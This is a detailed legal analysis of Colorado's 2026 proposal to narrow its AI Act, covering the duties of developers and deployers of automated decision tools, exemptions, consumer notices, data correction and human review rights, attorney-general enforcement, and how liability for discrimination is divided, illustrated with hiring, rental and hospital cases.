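An output meets the definition only if it is "a non-de minimis factor that is used in making a consequential decision" (*de minimis* means too small to matter) and it "affects the outcome of the decision". The draft gives examples of how an output can affect the outcome, such as by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

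The law firm Mayer Brown called this a higher bar than the 2024 Act's "substantial factor". Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary, *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*, also described the scope as narrower. Both are right about the text, since it is no longer enough that an output could have changed the decision.

In practice, the difference is probably small for most scores and rankings. The draft lists "scoring" as a way of affecting an outcome, so a regulator could argue that any score the decision maker took seriously is enough. A company would argue, also with support in the text, that the score must have changed the result, meaning that the applicant would have gotten the apartment without it.

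Timing also pushes companies toward the broader one. They have to tell people about the tool when they interact, usually before anyone knows whether the output will change anything. A careful company would give notice of any tool that might matter, which is close to the 2024 test.

The 2026 law can still cover a tool when a person makes the final decision. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, pointed out that the law's definitions of ADMT and "materially influence" do not address the human's role. The law took both definitions from the draft almost word for word. California's rules are much narrower. They apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC*. A tool falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

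TechNet's members had hoped in 2025 for a Colorado law limited to decisions that no human reviewed, but the working group didn't give them one. Another technology trade group, CCIA (2026), later complained that "non-de minimis factor" was a "significantly lower threshold" than California's, which suggests that the new test doesn't let most tools fall outside the law. The proposal narrows coverage mainly through its exclusions, its stricter condition for prices and its exemption for health care.

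The working group let the attorney general clarify the test with presumptions, examples and "objective indicators". In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two meanings of a de minimis factor, either a trifling one or one that is "not a substantial factor". According to Crenshaw, the department had chosen the second by October. This restored the phrase "substantial factor", which the working group had removed, but without its old definition.

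### Insurers, health care, schools and lenders

The proposal has no exemption for small companies, but it drops the duties from which the 2024 Act exempted them. A landlord with one building would owe applicants the same notices as a national chain. The proposal also leaves out the 2024 Act's rule that companies must prove they qualify for an exemption.

A Colorado statute already prohibits unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. Insurers subject to that statute would be "deemed compliant" with the proposal "in the practice of insurance". Other insurers would have to give people the disclosures required after an adverse decision, to the extent they apply. The proposal would still cover all insurers as employers. The 2024 Act had a similar exemption that also protected the developers that supply insurers, but the proposal does not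 mention those developers.

It's unclear whether an insurer that breaks the insurance statute still meets the proposal's standard for deemed compliance. Being subject to the statute seems to be enough, but the draft also refers to insurers that have "not met the deemed compliance standard", which suggests that an insurer has to do something to meet it.

The proposal's exemption for health care is much wider than the 2024 Act's. The Act exempted organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, only when an AI system made recommendations that a provider had to act on and that were not high-risk. The proposal exempts these organizations for everything except employment decisions, and it also exempts contractors for the services they provide to these organizations. HIPAA covers most hospitals, clinics and health insurers, so few health care decisions would trigger the full set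 of duties, although health care is still on the list of seven fields.

In return, health care organizations must give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies including automated decisions systems". They can put the notice in the paperwork they already hand out. They have further duties when they use ADMT to decide who gets financial aid.

The proposal does not exempt schools, but a school covered by FERPA, the federal student privacy law, can send notices and explanations through its usual FERPA channels. It can also handle corrections and reconsideration through its existing procedures for student records and appeals, if parents or eligible students have a reasonable way to request both.

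This arrangement works poorly for admissions. FERPA gives rights to people who have attended a school, so an applicant rejected because of a score has no FERPA rights at the university that rejected her. The draft doesn't specify what the university should offer her instead.

Lenders also remain covered. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires them to explain a refusal of credit, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act sometimes requires a notice too. The proposal lets them send one notice that meets both the federal and Colorado requirements, provided it arrives within thirty days. The applicant can still ask for a correction or a human review. The combined notice is only for credit, so a bank that used a score to refuse someone a checking account would have to write a separate explanation, unless the refusal was about fraud.

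The proposal has no equivalent to the 2024 Act's exemption for banks and credit unions. The Act exempted them if their regulators' rules on high-risk AI were at least as strict as its own and required regular audits for discrimination.

### Four cases

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks their résumés, and a recruiter reads only the top 30. The ranking is ADMT output, the decision is about employment, and the other 370 applicants lose their chance because of their rank. The proposal covers this under any interpretation, and the employer owes each of those 370 people an explanation.

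The draft's coverage is less clear for an applicant whose twelfth-place ranking helped her get an interview, but who then lost out to someone the interviewers liked better. The draft requires an explanation after any adverse decision in which covered ADMT "was used", so she would probably get one. But she can request a human review only if the tool "materially influences" the decision, which seems unlikely if the interviewers ignored the ranking.

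A hiring manager might paste the applications into a general chatbot and ask for a paragraph on each. If that is all she does, the exclusion for summaries probably applies, unless its odd last phrase limits it to paperwork. But even a plain summary can contain a judgment, such as a remark that an applicant changes jobs a lot. The draft excludes summaries in two places, on different terms. The exclusion in the definition of a consequential decision doesn't apply if the system produces an inference that "materially affects the outcome". The exclusion in the definition of ADMT has no such limit, so the employer would presumably rely on that one.

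If the manager then asks which three candidates look strongest, the chatbot is no longer just summarizing. Her employer might rely on the exclusion for general chatbots. Suppose the chatbot's terms prohibit using it for hiring and she ignored them. The exclusion doesn't apply to a chatbot that is "configured or intended to be used in a consequential decision", but the draft doesn't specify whose intention counts. If only the developer's intention counts, the chatbot isn't ADMT, and the applicants may never learn that it picked the shortlist. If the manager's intention also counts, her employer is a deployer, with all of a deployer's duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) refers to intention "by a person", which makes it easier to count the manager's.

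The hardest case is a landlord who buys a score from a tenant-screening company, turns down an applicant with a low one, and says he only glanced at it and decided on her income and references. The score is ADMT output and the decision is about housing, so coverage depends on whether the score influenced the decision. The attorney general would have to argue that it affected the outcome, not just that it could have.

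The landlord's other decisions that year would be evidence alongside his own account. If he had accepted nearly everyone with a score above 600 and nobody below it, the scores he glanced at mattered a good deal to his decisions. His account would be more believable if he had accepted several people with lower scores than the applicant's. The draft has no rule for weighing such evidence. The attorney general's later drafts would presume that an output influenced a decision if the decision maker looked at the output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw criticized this presumption because a reviewer can reach the same answer independently.

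Most such cases would never get that far, because the landlord decides at the start whether the score matters enough to require a notice. If he decides it doesn't, he sends nothing, and the applicant may not know there was a score to complain about.

A hospital that uses software to screen patients for discounted care is exempt from most of the proposal, but not from a separate clause on financial aid. If it turns a patient down, it has to describe the decision and the software's role, list the types of information it relied on, and explain how to ask for corrections. The clause refers to "ADMT" instead of "covered ADMT", so the hospital may owe these disclosures even if its staff gave the output almost no weight. The 2026 law changed the term to "covered ADMT".

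The patient could still get less than a rejected tenant would. The hospital can either explain a refusal afterward or give a general description in advance. If it chooses the general description, she might get a paragraph in her admission papers and then a refusal that doesn't mention software. It is also unclear whether she has a right to a human review, because the hospital must tell her how to request one "where applicable" and the draft doesn't define when that is.

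## What developers and deployers must do, and which duties disappear

Under the proposal, companies mostly have to pass on information. A developer must describe its tool to each deployer, and the deployer must tell people that it uses the tool and explain the tool's role to anyone it turns down. Neither has to check beforehand whether the tool discriminates, though requiring such checks was the main purpose of the 2024 Act.

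The proposal reuses the 2024 Act's section numbers, often for different subjects. For example, section 1704 (short for 6-1-1704) covered chatbots in the 2024 Act but covers notices in the proposal.

### What developers give deployers

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group defined developers to include companies that sell or license covered tools and companies that make components for them, but not companies that build a tool only for their own use. A bank that built its own lending model was both a developer and a deployer under the 2024 Act, but would be only a deployer under the proposal. That would change little for the bank, because the 2024 Act already excused it from writing documentation for itself.

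Under section 1702(1), a developer must make the following available to each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations and risks, including when not to use the tool
- instructions for using and monitoring the tool and, where applicable, for human review
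- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs to write its own notices and explanations.

The developer can keep trade secrets back, but it must tell the deployer that it has withheld something.

The only risks on this list are "known" ones. The 2024 Act required developers to disclose limitations that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", including risks of discrimination, and to describe how they had tested for them. Under the proposal, a developer that never tests its tool for bias might have no bias to disclose. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) says that developers no longer have to document discrimination risks under the 2026 law, whose list is nearly the same. That slightly overstates the change, since a developer that has found bias in its tool presumably has a "known risk" to disclose.

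Section 1702(2) requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, which the 2024 Act did not require as a separate duty. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to change the tool's intended use or affect its output in a way that matters for that use. Cosmetic changes and ordinary bug fixes don't count. The only deadline is "within a reasonable time", so a screening company could change how heavily it weighs old evictions and tell landlords some weeks later.

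Both duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions (section 1702(3)). The maker of a general chatbot would have neither duty toward an employer who violated its terms of use by using it to pick job candidates.

Developers must also keep compliance records for at least three years after creating them (section 1702(4)). These can include change logs, version numbers and the notices they sent to deployers.

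### What deployers tell people

A deployer must give consumers a "clear and conspicuous notice" that it uses covered ADMT for consequential decisions, and tell them how to find out more (section 1704(1)). It can do this with a prominent public notice near where the transaction happens (section 1704(2)), such as a link beside the button that submits a rental application. One sentence on a website could therefore serve every applicant, without naming the tool or describing what it measures.

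The 2024 Act required much more. Deployers had to notify each person directly where they could, describe the system in plain language, and mention any right to opt out of profiling under the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general data privacy law. The proposal would keep that right by leaving the Privacy Act in place, but it wouldn't require the new notice to mention it.

The notice may not have to come before the tool is used. Mayer Brown called it a "pre-use notice", but Argento and Gordon wrote in *Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Law Could Be on the Chopping Block* that employers could give it before or while using the tool. The draft requires notice "when a deployer uses" the tool, which fits the second reading better. The difference is small for most applicants, because they deal with the company before it decides anything. It could matter to an employee whose employer uses software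 to choose whom to lay off, because she never applied for anything. The 2026 law requires notice "prior to" the use.

Under section 1704(3), the deployer has thirty calendar days after an adverse outcome to provide a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. By the same deadline, the deployer must also explain how to request more information about the tool and the data, how to request and correct personal data, and how to request a human review, "if available". The proposal is stricter on timing than the 2024 Act, which set no deadline for its explanation.

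The proposal's disclosure requirement is weaker on content than the 2024 Act's, which called for the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision. A description of the tool's role can be much less informative. A landlord might tell a renter that a screening score was one of the factors in declining her application without telling her what was wrong with it. The attorney general would have to adopt rules on these disclosures by December 31, 2026, and could ask for more detail.

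The 2024 Act also required deployers to disclose the type and source of the data without being asked. Under the proposal, a person has to ask for this information and for the tool's name, version and developer. Arnold & Porter noted the same change in the 2026 law. The process for asking must be "simple to follow", but the draft sets no deadline for the answer. The deployer has to supply only what it reasonably knows or what the developer gave it. A deployer that withholds a trade secret must tell the person so. The 2024 Act also required the deployer to give a basis for withholding the information.

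Finally, deployers must keep records for at least three years from the date of each decision (section 1703(1)). KUNC's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026) reported that under the bill based on the proposal, deployers would have to keep the information behind a decision, such as credit scores. Neither the proposal nor the 2026 law explicitly requires this. Both require "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version numbers, change logs and notes on changes made to reduce risks. A landlord could argue that copies of his notices and explanations are enough, and the credit score might then be gone by the time anyone investigated.

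### Correcting the data

A person may ask a deployer to correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data" that it used in a covered decision (section 1705(1)). She can ask even if the decision wasn't adverse to her, whereas the 2026 law requires an adverse outcome.

The right to correct data doesn't extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A renter can correct a false eviction record, but she can't demand a change to the score that a tool calculated from it. The draft doesn't require the landlord to run the tool again with the corrected data. She would need a human review to get a new decision.

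Argento and Gordon listed correction requests among the duties that the proposal would remove, but the draft includes a right to request a correction. The strength of that right depends on the Privacy Act, because corrections must be "consistent with section 6-1-1306" of that law. Under *C.R.S. Section 6-1-1306*, a company has 45 days to respond to a request and can take another 45 if it reasonably needs them. If it refuses, the person can appeal within the company, which has 45 days to respond, or up to 105 with an extension. The company must then tell the person that they can contact the attorney general.

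It is harder to tell whether the Privacy Act's exclusions also apply. That law doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Colorado Privacy Act*, and it covers only companies above certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 consumers a year. If these limits applied, rejected job applicants and the tenants of most small landlords would have no right to correct their data.

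That would be a strange result, because the draft's definition of "consumer" expressly includes employees and job applicants. The correction right also cites only the Privacy Act's section on rights and procedures, not the section that sets the thresholds. But the draft builds its definition on the Privacy Act's, which excludes both groups, and Argento and Gordon were unsure whether the proposal would extend Privacy Act duties to data about applicants and employees. The 2026 law settles this in the applicants' favor. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026), it also lifts some other exceptions for correction requests, including one tied to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law.

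### Whether anyone has to grant a human review

Section 1701 sets a fairly demanding standard for "meaningful human review". The deployer must designate someone with authority to approve, change or override the decision. That person must be trained for the job, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the tool's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

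The draft doesn't define "primary evidence", but for a renter it would presumably mean pay stubs and court records rather than a score based on them. The reviewer can be the same person who made the original decision. The draft sets no deadline for finishing the review and doesn't require an explanation of the result.

The proposal is less clear about when a deployer must provide this review. Under section 1705(2), a person "may request" review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but the section doesn't state that the deployer must agree. Section 1704(3) requires instructions for requesting a review only "if available". Government Technology concluded that the wording did not appear to guarantee a review.

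A company could argue that the working group let deployers choose whether to offer human review. The draft uses "the deployer shall" for notices and explanations, so the phrase's absence from the human review provision looks deliberate. The correction right also uses "may request", but the Privacy Act requires a response to correction requests, and no other law requires one to requests for human review. On this reading, a deployer that offers no reviews could leave them out of its letters and ignore anyone who asked for one.

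But other parts of the draft make little sense on that reading. Section 1705(3) lets schools use their existing procedures to satisfy the "correction and reconsideration requirements of this section", which implies that reconsideration is a requirement. Section 1706(1) makes the "consumer rights" in section 1705 enforceable by the attorney general, who would have nothing to enforce if a deployer could ignore every request. "If available" can also refer to the limit in section 1705(2), so that a review is available whenever it is commercially reasonable. This seems the better reading, although a company could reasonably argue otherwise. The 2026 law removes most of the doubt by dropping "if available" and stating that the deployer "shall provide" an opportunity for review, but it keeps "to the extent commercially reasonable".

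The draft doesn't define that phrase. The employer that used a ranking to reject 370 job applicants without reading their résumés would need about 123 hours, or three weeks of one person's time, if all of them asked for a review and each review took twenty minutes. It might call that unreasonable for a single vacancy, but that would be harder to argue if only five people asked. "To the extent" also suggests that a company should do as much as it reasonably can, such as reviewing the applicants who point to a specific error, instead of refusing everyone.

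Under the 2024 Act, an appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible". Having someone read an application is nearly always technically feasible, so deployers could hardly refuse because of the cost. The Sum & Substance reported that some companies and schools had warned that appeals would take up most of their staff's time. The new wording addresses that complaint, but it makes a person's chance of review depend partly on how many others were turned down.

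The draft requires the attorney general to make rules only for the disclosures after an adverse outcome, although Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026) reported that the rules would have to cover human reconsideration and data correction. The attorney general could define "commercially reasonable" under a general rulemaking power, but wouldn't have to.

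### The duties compared

In a Colorado Sun story, Senator Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the 2026 bill "more of a notice bill" than the 2024 Act, which required companies to assess how their technology worked. That description also fits the March 2026 proposal.

| Duty | 2024 Act | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers (1702(1), 1703(1)) | Removed |
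| Documentation for deployers | Foreseeable uses, training data, limitations, discrimination risks, testing and data governance (1702(2)) | Intended uses, training data, known limitations and risks, instructions (1702(1)) |
| Notice of updates to deployers | No separate duty | Material updates, within a reasonable time (1702(2)) |
| Public statement about systems and risks | Developers and deployers (1702(4), 1703(5)) | Removed |
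| Risk-management program | Deployers (1703(2)) | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, at least once a year (1703(3)) | Removed |
| Annual check for discrimination | Deployers (1703(3)(g)) | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers, within 90 days (1702(5), 1703(7)) | Removed |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after last use (1703(3)(f)) | Developers and deployers keep compliance records for three years (1702(4), 1703(1)) |
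| Notice of the tool's use | Direct, before the decision, with a description of the system (1703(4)(a)) | General notice or public posting (1704(1)–(2)) |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and data types and sources; no deadline (1703(4)(b)) | The decision and the tool's role within 30 days; data types and sources on request (1704(3)) |
| Correction | Any incorrect personal data the system processed (1703(4)(b)) | Inaccurate personal data, but not scores or opinions (1705(1)) |
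| Human review | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible (1703(4)(b)) | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable (1705(2)) |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | All systems meant to interact with consumers, unless obvious (1704) | Removed |
| Defenses for careful companies | Presumption of reasonable care; affirmative defense (1702(1), 1703(1), 1706(3)) | Removed |

Removing the duty of reasonable care matters most, because the other duties to prevent discrimination were largely ways of showing that care. Under the 2024 Act, the attorney general could have sued a landlord for ignoring an obvious risk of discrimination in a scoring tool. Under the proposal, the landlord would break the AI law only by failing to meet duties such as giving notices and explanations. Existing discrimination laws would still apply to the landlord's decisions.

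Companies would also no longer have to tell the state about discrimination they discovered. The attorney general would lose a specific power to require companies to hand over their risk policies and impact assessments within ninety days, though under the proposal these documents usually would not exist.

Companies would also lose the 2024 Act's presumption of reasonable care and its affirmative defense. The proposal has no equivalent to either, so a company that has already paid for a risk program would get no specific legal credit for it. Companies would have ninety days to cure most violations, whether or not they had such a program.

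The proposal leaves some assessments in place. Under C.R.S. Section 6-1-1309, a company covered by the Privacy Act must still carry out a data protection assessment before profiling people in ways that pose a reasonably foreseeable risk of "unlawful disparate impact". The Code of Colorado Regulations applies this duty even when a human reviews the output or takes part in the decision. So a large company that scores its customers might have to do much of the same analysis anyway. But because of the Privacy Act's exclusions, employers don't owe an assessment for software that screens job applicants, and landlords too small to be covered by the act don't owe one at all.

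### A renter turned down in March 2027

Suppose a company with 200 employees and several thousand apartments in Denver uses a screening firm's scores and rejects anyone below 600. A renter applies on its website on March 1, 2027. Under the proposal, the company gives enough notice if a link beside the "submit" button leads to a page stating that it uses automated tools in rental decisions and explaining how to learn more.

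On March 3, the screening firm returns a score of 540, partly because it has confused her with someone with the same name who was evicted in 2024. The company rejects her that day and has until April 2 to explain the decision.

It sends a letter on the last day. The letter says that the company turned her down because her score was below its minimum, and tells her how to get more information, correct her data and ask for a review. The letter doesn't mention an eviction, and under the proposal it probably doesn't have to.

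The same day, she asks for her data. If the Privacy Act's timetable applies, the company has until May 17 to respond. She sees the eviction record only then, and asks for a correction at once. The company has until July 1 to act, or until August 15 if it needs an extension. August 15 is more than five months after she applied.

She may not get even that far with the landlord. *C.R.S. Section 6-1-1304* exempts the use of consumer reports from the Privacy Act to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates it, and tenant-screening reports are generally consumer reports. If the exemption carries over to the proposal, the landlord could send her to the screening firm, where she would have to dispute the record under federal law. The same problem could arise under the 2026 law, which lifts some exemptions for corrections but not this one.

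Her better option is to request a human review on April 2, without waiting for the data. A trained manager would have to consider evidence beyond the score, such as her pay stubs and rental history, and might find the mistake by checking the court record. The company has several thousand apartments, so it would struggle to argue that one review was commercially unreasonable. But it has no deadline for the review and doesn't have to hold the apartment in the meantime, so someone else will probably have moved in by then. If the manager overrules the decision, she is likely to get, at most, approval for another vacancy.

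Under the 2024 Act, much of the work would have come before March 1. The screening firm would have had to give the landlord documentation of how it had tested the score and reduced bias. The landlord would have needed a risk program and an impact assessment covering the tool's known limitations and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The landlord would also have had to tell the renter directly, before deciding, what the tool was for and how it worked.

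These steps might not have prevented the mistake. The assessments were about discrimination, and mixing up two people with the same name isn't discrimination in itself. The assessments would have been more likely to reveal the problem if it affected one group more than others, for example because many people in an ethnic minority shared a few surnames.

The larger difference for her would have come after the rejection, when the landlord would have had to tell her, without being asked, the principal reasons and the types and sources of data behind the score. She could have learned from the first letter that the tool used eviction records, and appealed on that ground. But the 2024 Act set no deadline for the letter, so it could have arrived after April 2.

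## Enforcement and who is liable for discrimination

Under the proposal, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the AI law, for example by skipping a notice or ignoring a request to correct data. If a company's decision discriminates against someone, the company violates existing discrimination law, and the victim keeps whatever remedies that law provides. For discrimination cases, the proposal mainly adds rules for dividing fault between developers and deployers.

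Suppose a landlord uses a screening score to turn down a renter and never sends her the explanation he owes her. She can complain to the attorney general, but she can't sue over the missing explanation. If she thinks the score discriminates against people of her race, she can file a charge with the Colorado Civil Rights Division. The Division investigates discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, according to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. The draft would bar the landlord from defending himself by showing that he had followed the AI law or by blaming the software.

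### The attorney general and the ninety days

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft would make any violation of the new duties an unfair or deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. That statute normally lets district attorneys and injured consumers sue too, so the draft makes any part of the statute inapplicable if it conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive enforcement authority. The draft also states twice that it creates no new private right of action, meaning a right for individuals to sue under the law. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce was particularly happy with this and with how the group had assigned liability, The Sum & Substance reported.

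Before suing, the attorney general must send the company written notice of the alleged violation. The company then has ninety days (sixty in the 2026 law) to fix the problem and describe the fix in writing. If it does, the attorney general can't seek civil penalties for that violation but can still ask a court for an order to prevent future ones. The text suggests that the attorney general must also wait ninety days before seeking such an order, because the notice and the ninety days must come before any "action alleging a violation", regardless of the remedy. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, however, wrote that the attorney general would not have to wait.

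Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to a cure period. If a violation comes to light during a lawsuit, fixing it within ninety days of notice doesn't cancel the penalty, though the court may consider the fix.

The draft doesn't define "repeated", and the definition matters because software tends to make the same mistake with everyone. A landlord whose system fails to send 300 explanations has arguably committed 300 violations. If those count as repeated, few companies that use these tools at scale would ever get a cure period. If a violation is repeated only when it follows an earlier notice, nearly every company would get a cure period for its first mistake, however large. The second reading seems better, since the first would leave the cure period useful mainly to companies with a single violation.

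The draft doesn't define "cure" either. Sending the 300 letters late would presumably be enough, even if other tenants were living in the apartments by then. The 2024 Act had no cure period, and its affirmative defense was for companies that found their own mistakes. Under the proposal, a company can wait for the attorney general to find them. Not looking might be safer, because if an internal review found a problem and the company did nothing, the review would help the attorney general prove a knowing violation.

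### How the draft divides the fault

Section 1706.5 covers lawsuits under state discrimination law, mainly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, over consequential decisions that involved a covered tool. It doesn't cover federal claims, so an applicant who sued under both state and federal law could face different liability rules in the same case.

The court divides fault among deployers and developers according to "their relative fault for the violation of existing law". The draft lists no factors for this. If the discrimination was intentional, the court can ask who intended it. Disparate impact is harder, because a company can be liable for a neutral-looking rule without having been careless. A court would probably look at who controlled the cause of the disparity, such as who chose the training data and who set the cutoff score. The person suing bears no share of the fault unless existing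 law already assigns her one. The draft also keeps the ordinary procedural rules for bringing another company into the case.

A developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used the tool in a way "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for by the developer". If a developer sells a tool for sorting customer emails and an employer uses it to sort job applications, the developer isn't liable. But if the developer's contract forbids using the tool for hiring while its sales staff demonstrate it on résumés, the developer has marketed that use, so the ban in the contract probably doesn't protect it. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 law, recommends that developers spell out intended uses in their documentation. This is sensible, but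 a developer can still be liable for a use that it left out of the documentation and marketed anyway.

Under the March 2026 draft, a developer isn't liable for a use just because it was foreseeable. The liability amendment that helped defeat the August 2025 deal would have covered any use a developer could reasonably anticipate. Under the new draft, a developer could know that half its customers use its email tool for hiring and still avoid liability, as long as it never designed, sold or set up the tool for that purpose. But a court might infer from this knowledge that the developer did intend the use, especially if it kept adding features that only recruiters would want.

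Deployers remain liable for their "independent acts or omissions", including using a tool in a way the developer never intended. Oddly, the draft makes this conditional on the developer having met its documentation duties. A landlord who misused a tool might argue that he isn't liable because the developer never told him what the tool was for. He would probably lose, since nothing else in the section removes his existing liability under discrimination law. The developer's own protection has no such condition, so a developer could break its documentation duties and still owe the renter nothing, although the attorney general could pursue it for the missing documents.

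The section also preserves any liability a company has "separate and apart from liability under this section". This clause plausibly preserves other kinds of claims, such as one for a defective product. A renter might argue that discrimination law is also separate from the section, so a developer is liable for unintended uses, but that reading is less plausible because it would make the developer's protection pointless.

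### The limit on contracts

The draft limits indemnities, which are contract clauses that require one company to cover another's liability. An indemnity is void to the extent that it covers damages for a company's "own acts or omissions" in violation of Colorado discrimination law. Without this limit, a large software firm could use its standard contract to make employers pay whatever the firm owed in discrimination cases, which would largely defeat the purpose of dividing the fault. The limit also prevents employers from shifting their share to developers.

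Two published summaries got this ban wrong. The Sum & Substance reported that the draft "doesn't limit the enforceability of contract terms" between a deployer and a developer. But the draft's wording is "does not otherwise limit," which leaves the ban just above it in force. Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the ban as covering liability for violations of the bill itself, but it covers only damages for discrimination. It wouldn't stop a developer from agreeing to pay a landlord's penalties for missing notices. The ban also doesn't mention federal law, so a contract could apparently still shift damages under federal civil rights statutes from one company to the other.

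As an exception, a developer that met its documentation duties can enforce a deployer's promise to cover the developer's costs if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer didn't intend or sell it for. The documentation requirement makes sense because a developer should have to tell customers what a tool is for before charging them for misusing it. The developer wouldn't owe state discrimination damages for such a use anyway, so the exception would mostly help with its legal fees. Either company can also buy insurance.

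Colorado already has a similar rule for builders. *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* voids construction contract clauses that make one business pay for another's negligence. Lawmakers wrote in the statute that construction companies had been using such clauses to get around the purpose of tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

### A $200,000 award

Suppose an employer uses a ranking tool as the developer advertised it, and a court finds that the ranking discriminated against an older applicant. The court awards her $200,000 and assigns 40 percent of the fault to the developer and 60 percent to the employer. The employer is bankrupt and has no assets or insurance to pay her. How much she can collect from the developer depends on the liability rule.

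| Rule | The developer pays | The applicant goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $200,000 | Nothing |
| Several liability | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Protection for unintended use | Nothing | $200,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the developer would have a claim against the employer for $120,000, but it would be worthless. Under several liability, each company would owe only its own share. The last row assumes instead that the employer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. The employer would then owe the whole award, and the applicant would get none of it.

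The heading of the draft's subsection on relative fault uses the phrase "several liability", but the text only divides the fault and doesn't limit what each company pays. Another subsection provides that nothing in the section creates joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". The 2026 law kept this wording, and Holland & Knight wrote of that law that joint and several liability "is not created". That is correct, but it doesn't settle what existing law permits.

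Colorado abandoned joint and several liability for most injury cases in 1986, as part of the tort reforms described in *Application of the Pro Rata Liability, Comparative Negligence and Contribution Statutes*. Under section 13-21-111.5, no defendant in a lawsuit over "a death or an injury to person or property" pays more than its percentage of the fault. This limit does not apply to defendants who "consciously conspire and deliberately pursue a common plan" to commit a wrong. An employer that simply bought software from a vendor would hardly fit that description.

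The courts have applied this rule strictly. *Blakeland v Taghavi* (Taubman, 2023) concerned a gas station whose tanks had leaked under an earlier owner and again under a later one, polluting the land next door. The trial court found the harm indivisible and held both owners liable for the full $490,000. The Colorado Court of Appeals reversed that ruling on liability because the statute requires a division even when the harm is indivisible. The state's Supreme Court had already applied the statute in *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* to divide liability between a careless defendant and one who did harm on purpose, in an opinion by Justice Kourlis from which three justices dissented.

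The bankrupt employer wouldn't have to be a party to the lawsuit, because a defendant can name an absent company and the jury can assign it part of the fault. The statute also forbids telling jurors how their division of fault among defendants will affect the plaintiff. If both companies were defendants and the jurors put 60 percent of the fault on the employer, the judge couldn't tell them that this would cost the plaintiff $120,000.

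Neither case was about discrimination, so it is not certain that the rule applies. An applicant could argue that being turned down for a job isn't an "injury to person or property". A developer could cite *Non-Party Liability*, a chapter on Colorado law, which defines a "tortious act" under the statute as nearly any civil wrong except breach of contract. But that definition is for the conspiracy exception, so it supports the developer only indirectly. Several liability still seems more likely, because the courts have read the statute strictly and the draft's heading also supports it. The applicant would probably collect $80,000.

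The same rule could hurt her if the employer could pay but the developer were a failed start-up, because the employer would owe only $120,000. If existing discrimination law would have made the employer pay in full, she could cite the proposal's provision that nothing in it "limits or reduces any existing rights or remedies". The draft doesn't settle whether that provision or the division of fault prevails.

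### Who should bear the loss

In the example, both companies are at fault, the applicant is blameless, and someone must bear a $120,000 loss. The best argument for joint and several liability is that the applicant shouldn't bear it. She didn't choose the software, couldn't inspect it, and had no practical way to insure herself against the employer's bankruptcy. The developer chose its customer and can spread the loss across its other customers. Joint and several liability would also give the developer a reason to be careful about whom it sells to.

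Joint liability also fits Senator Rodriguez's point that deployers don't fully know what they are buying. By his account, his amendment would still have let a developer avoid shared liability by proving that it had done nothing wrong, so the company that understood the tool best would have had to produce the evidence.

Joint liability is a problem because what a developer pays may have little to do with what it did. A developer that was 5 percent at fault could owe the whole $200,000, even if the employer had caused most of the harm by adding its own criteria. Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation told senators in 2025 that developers "don't have control over customizations of the folks they sell to", according to The Sum & Substance. Joint liability would also give victims of AI discrimination more protection than Colorado gives people whose neighbors pollute their land. Its supporters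 could reply that the general rule is unfair too, but that would be a reason to change it for everyone.

The best argument for several liability comes from the business side, which says that developers and deployers should each answer for what they control. Each company would have a reason to fix its own part, and neither would have to worry about the other's finances. This works well if both companies can pay and it is clear who caused what. But if an employer trains a vendor's model on its own past hires and the model learns to prefer younger people, the vendor will blame the data and the employer will blame the model. The applicant will then need evidence that only the two companies have. If the employer is bankrupt, she loses $2,000 for every percentage point of fault that shifts from the vendor to the employer.

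The protection for unintended uses is easy to defend in the email example, because a developer can't test for a use it never thought of. It is harder to defend if the developer knew about the use and kept selling. A foreseeability test like the one in Rodriguez's amendment would have exposed that developer to liability, but it might also have exposed the maker of a general chatbot, who can anticipate almost any use. Making developers liable for uses they actually knew about would have been a reasonable compromise, although it would have given them a reason to avoid learning how customers use their products.

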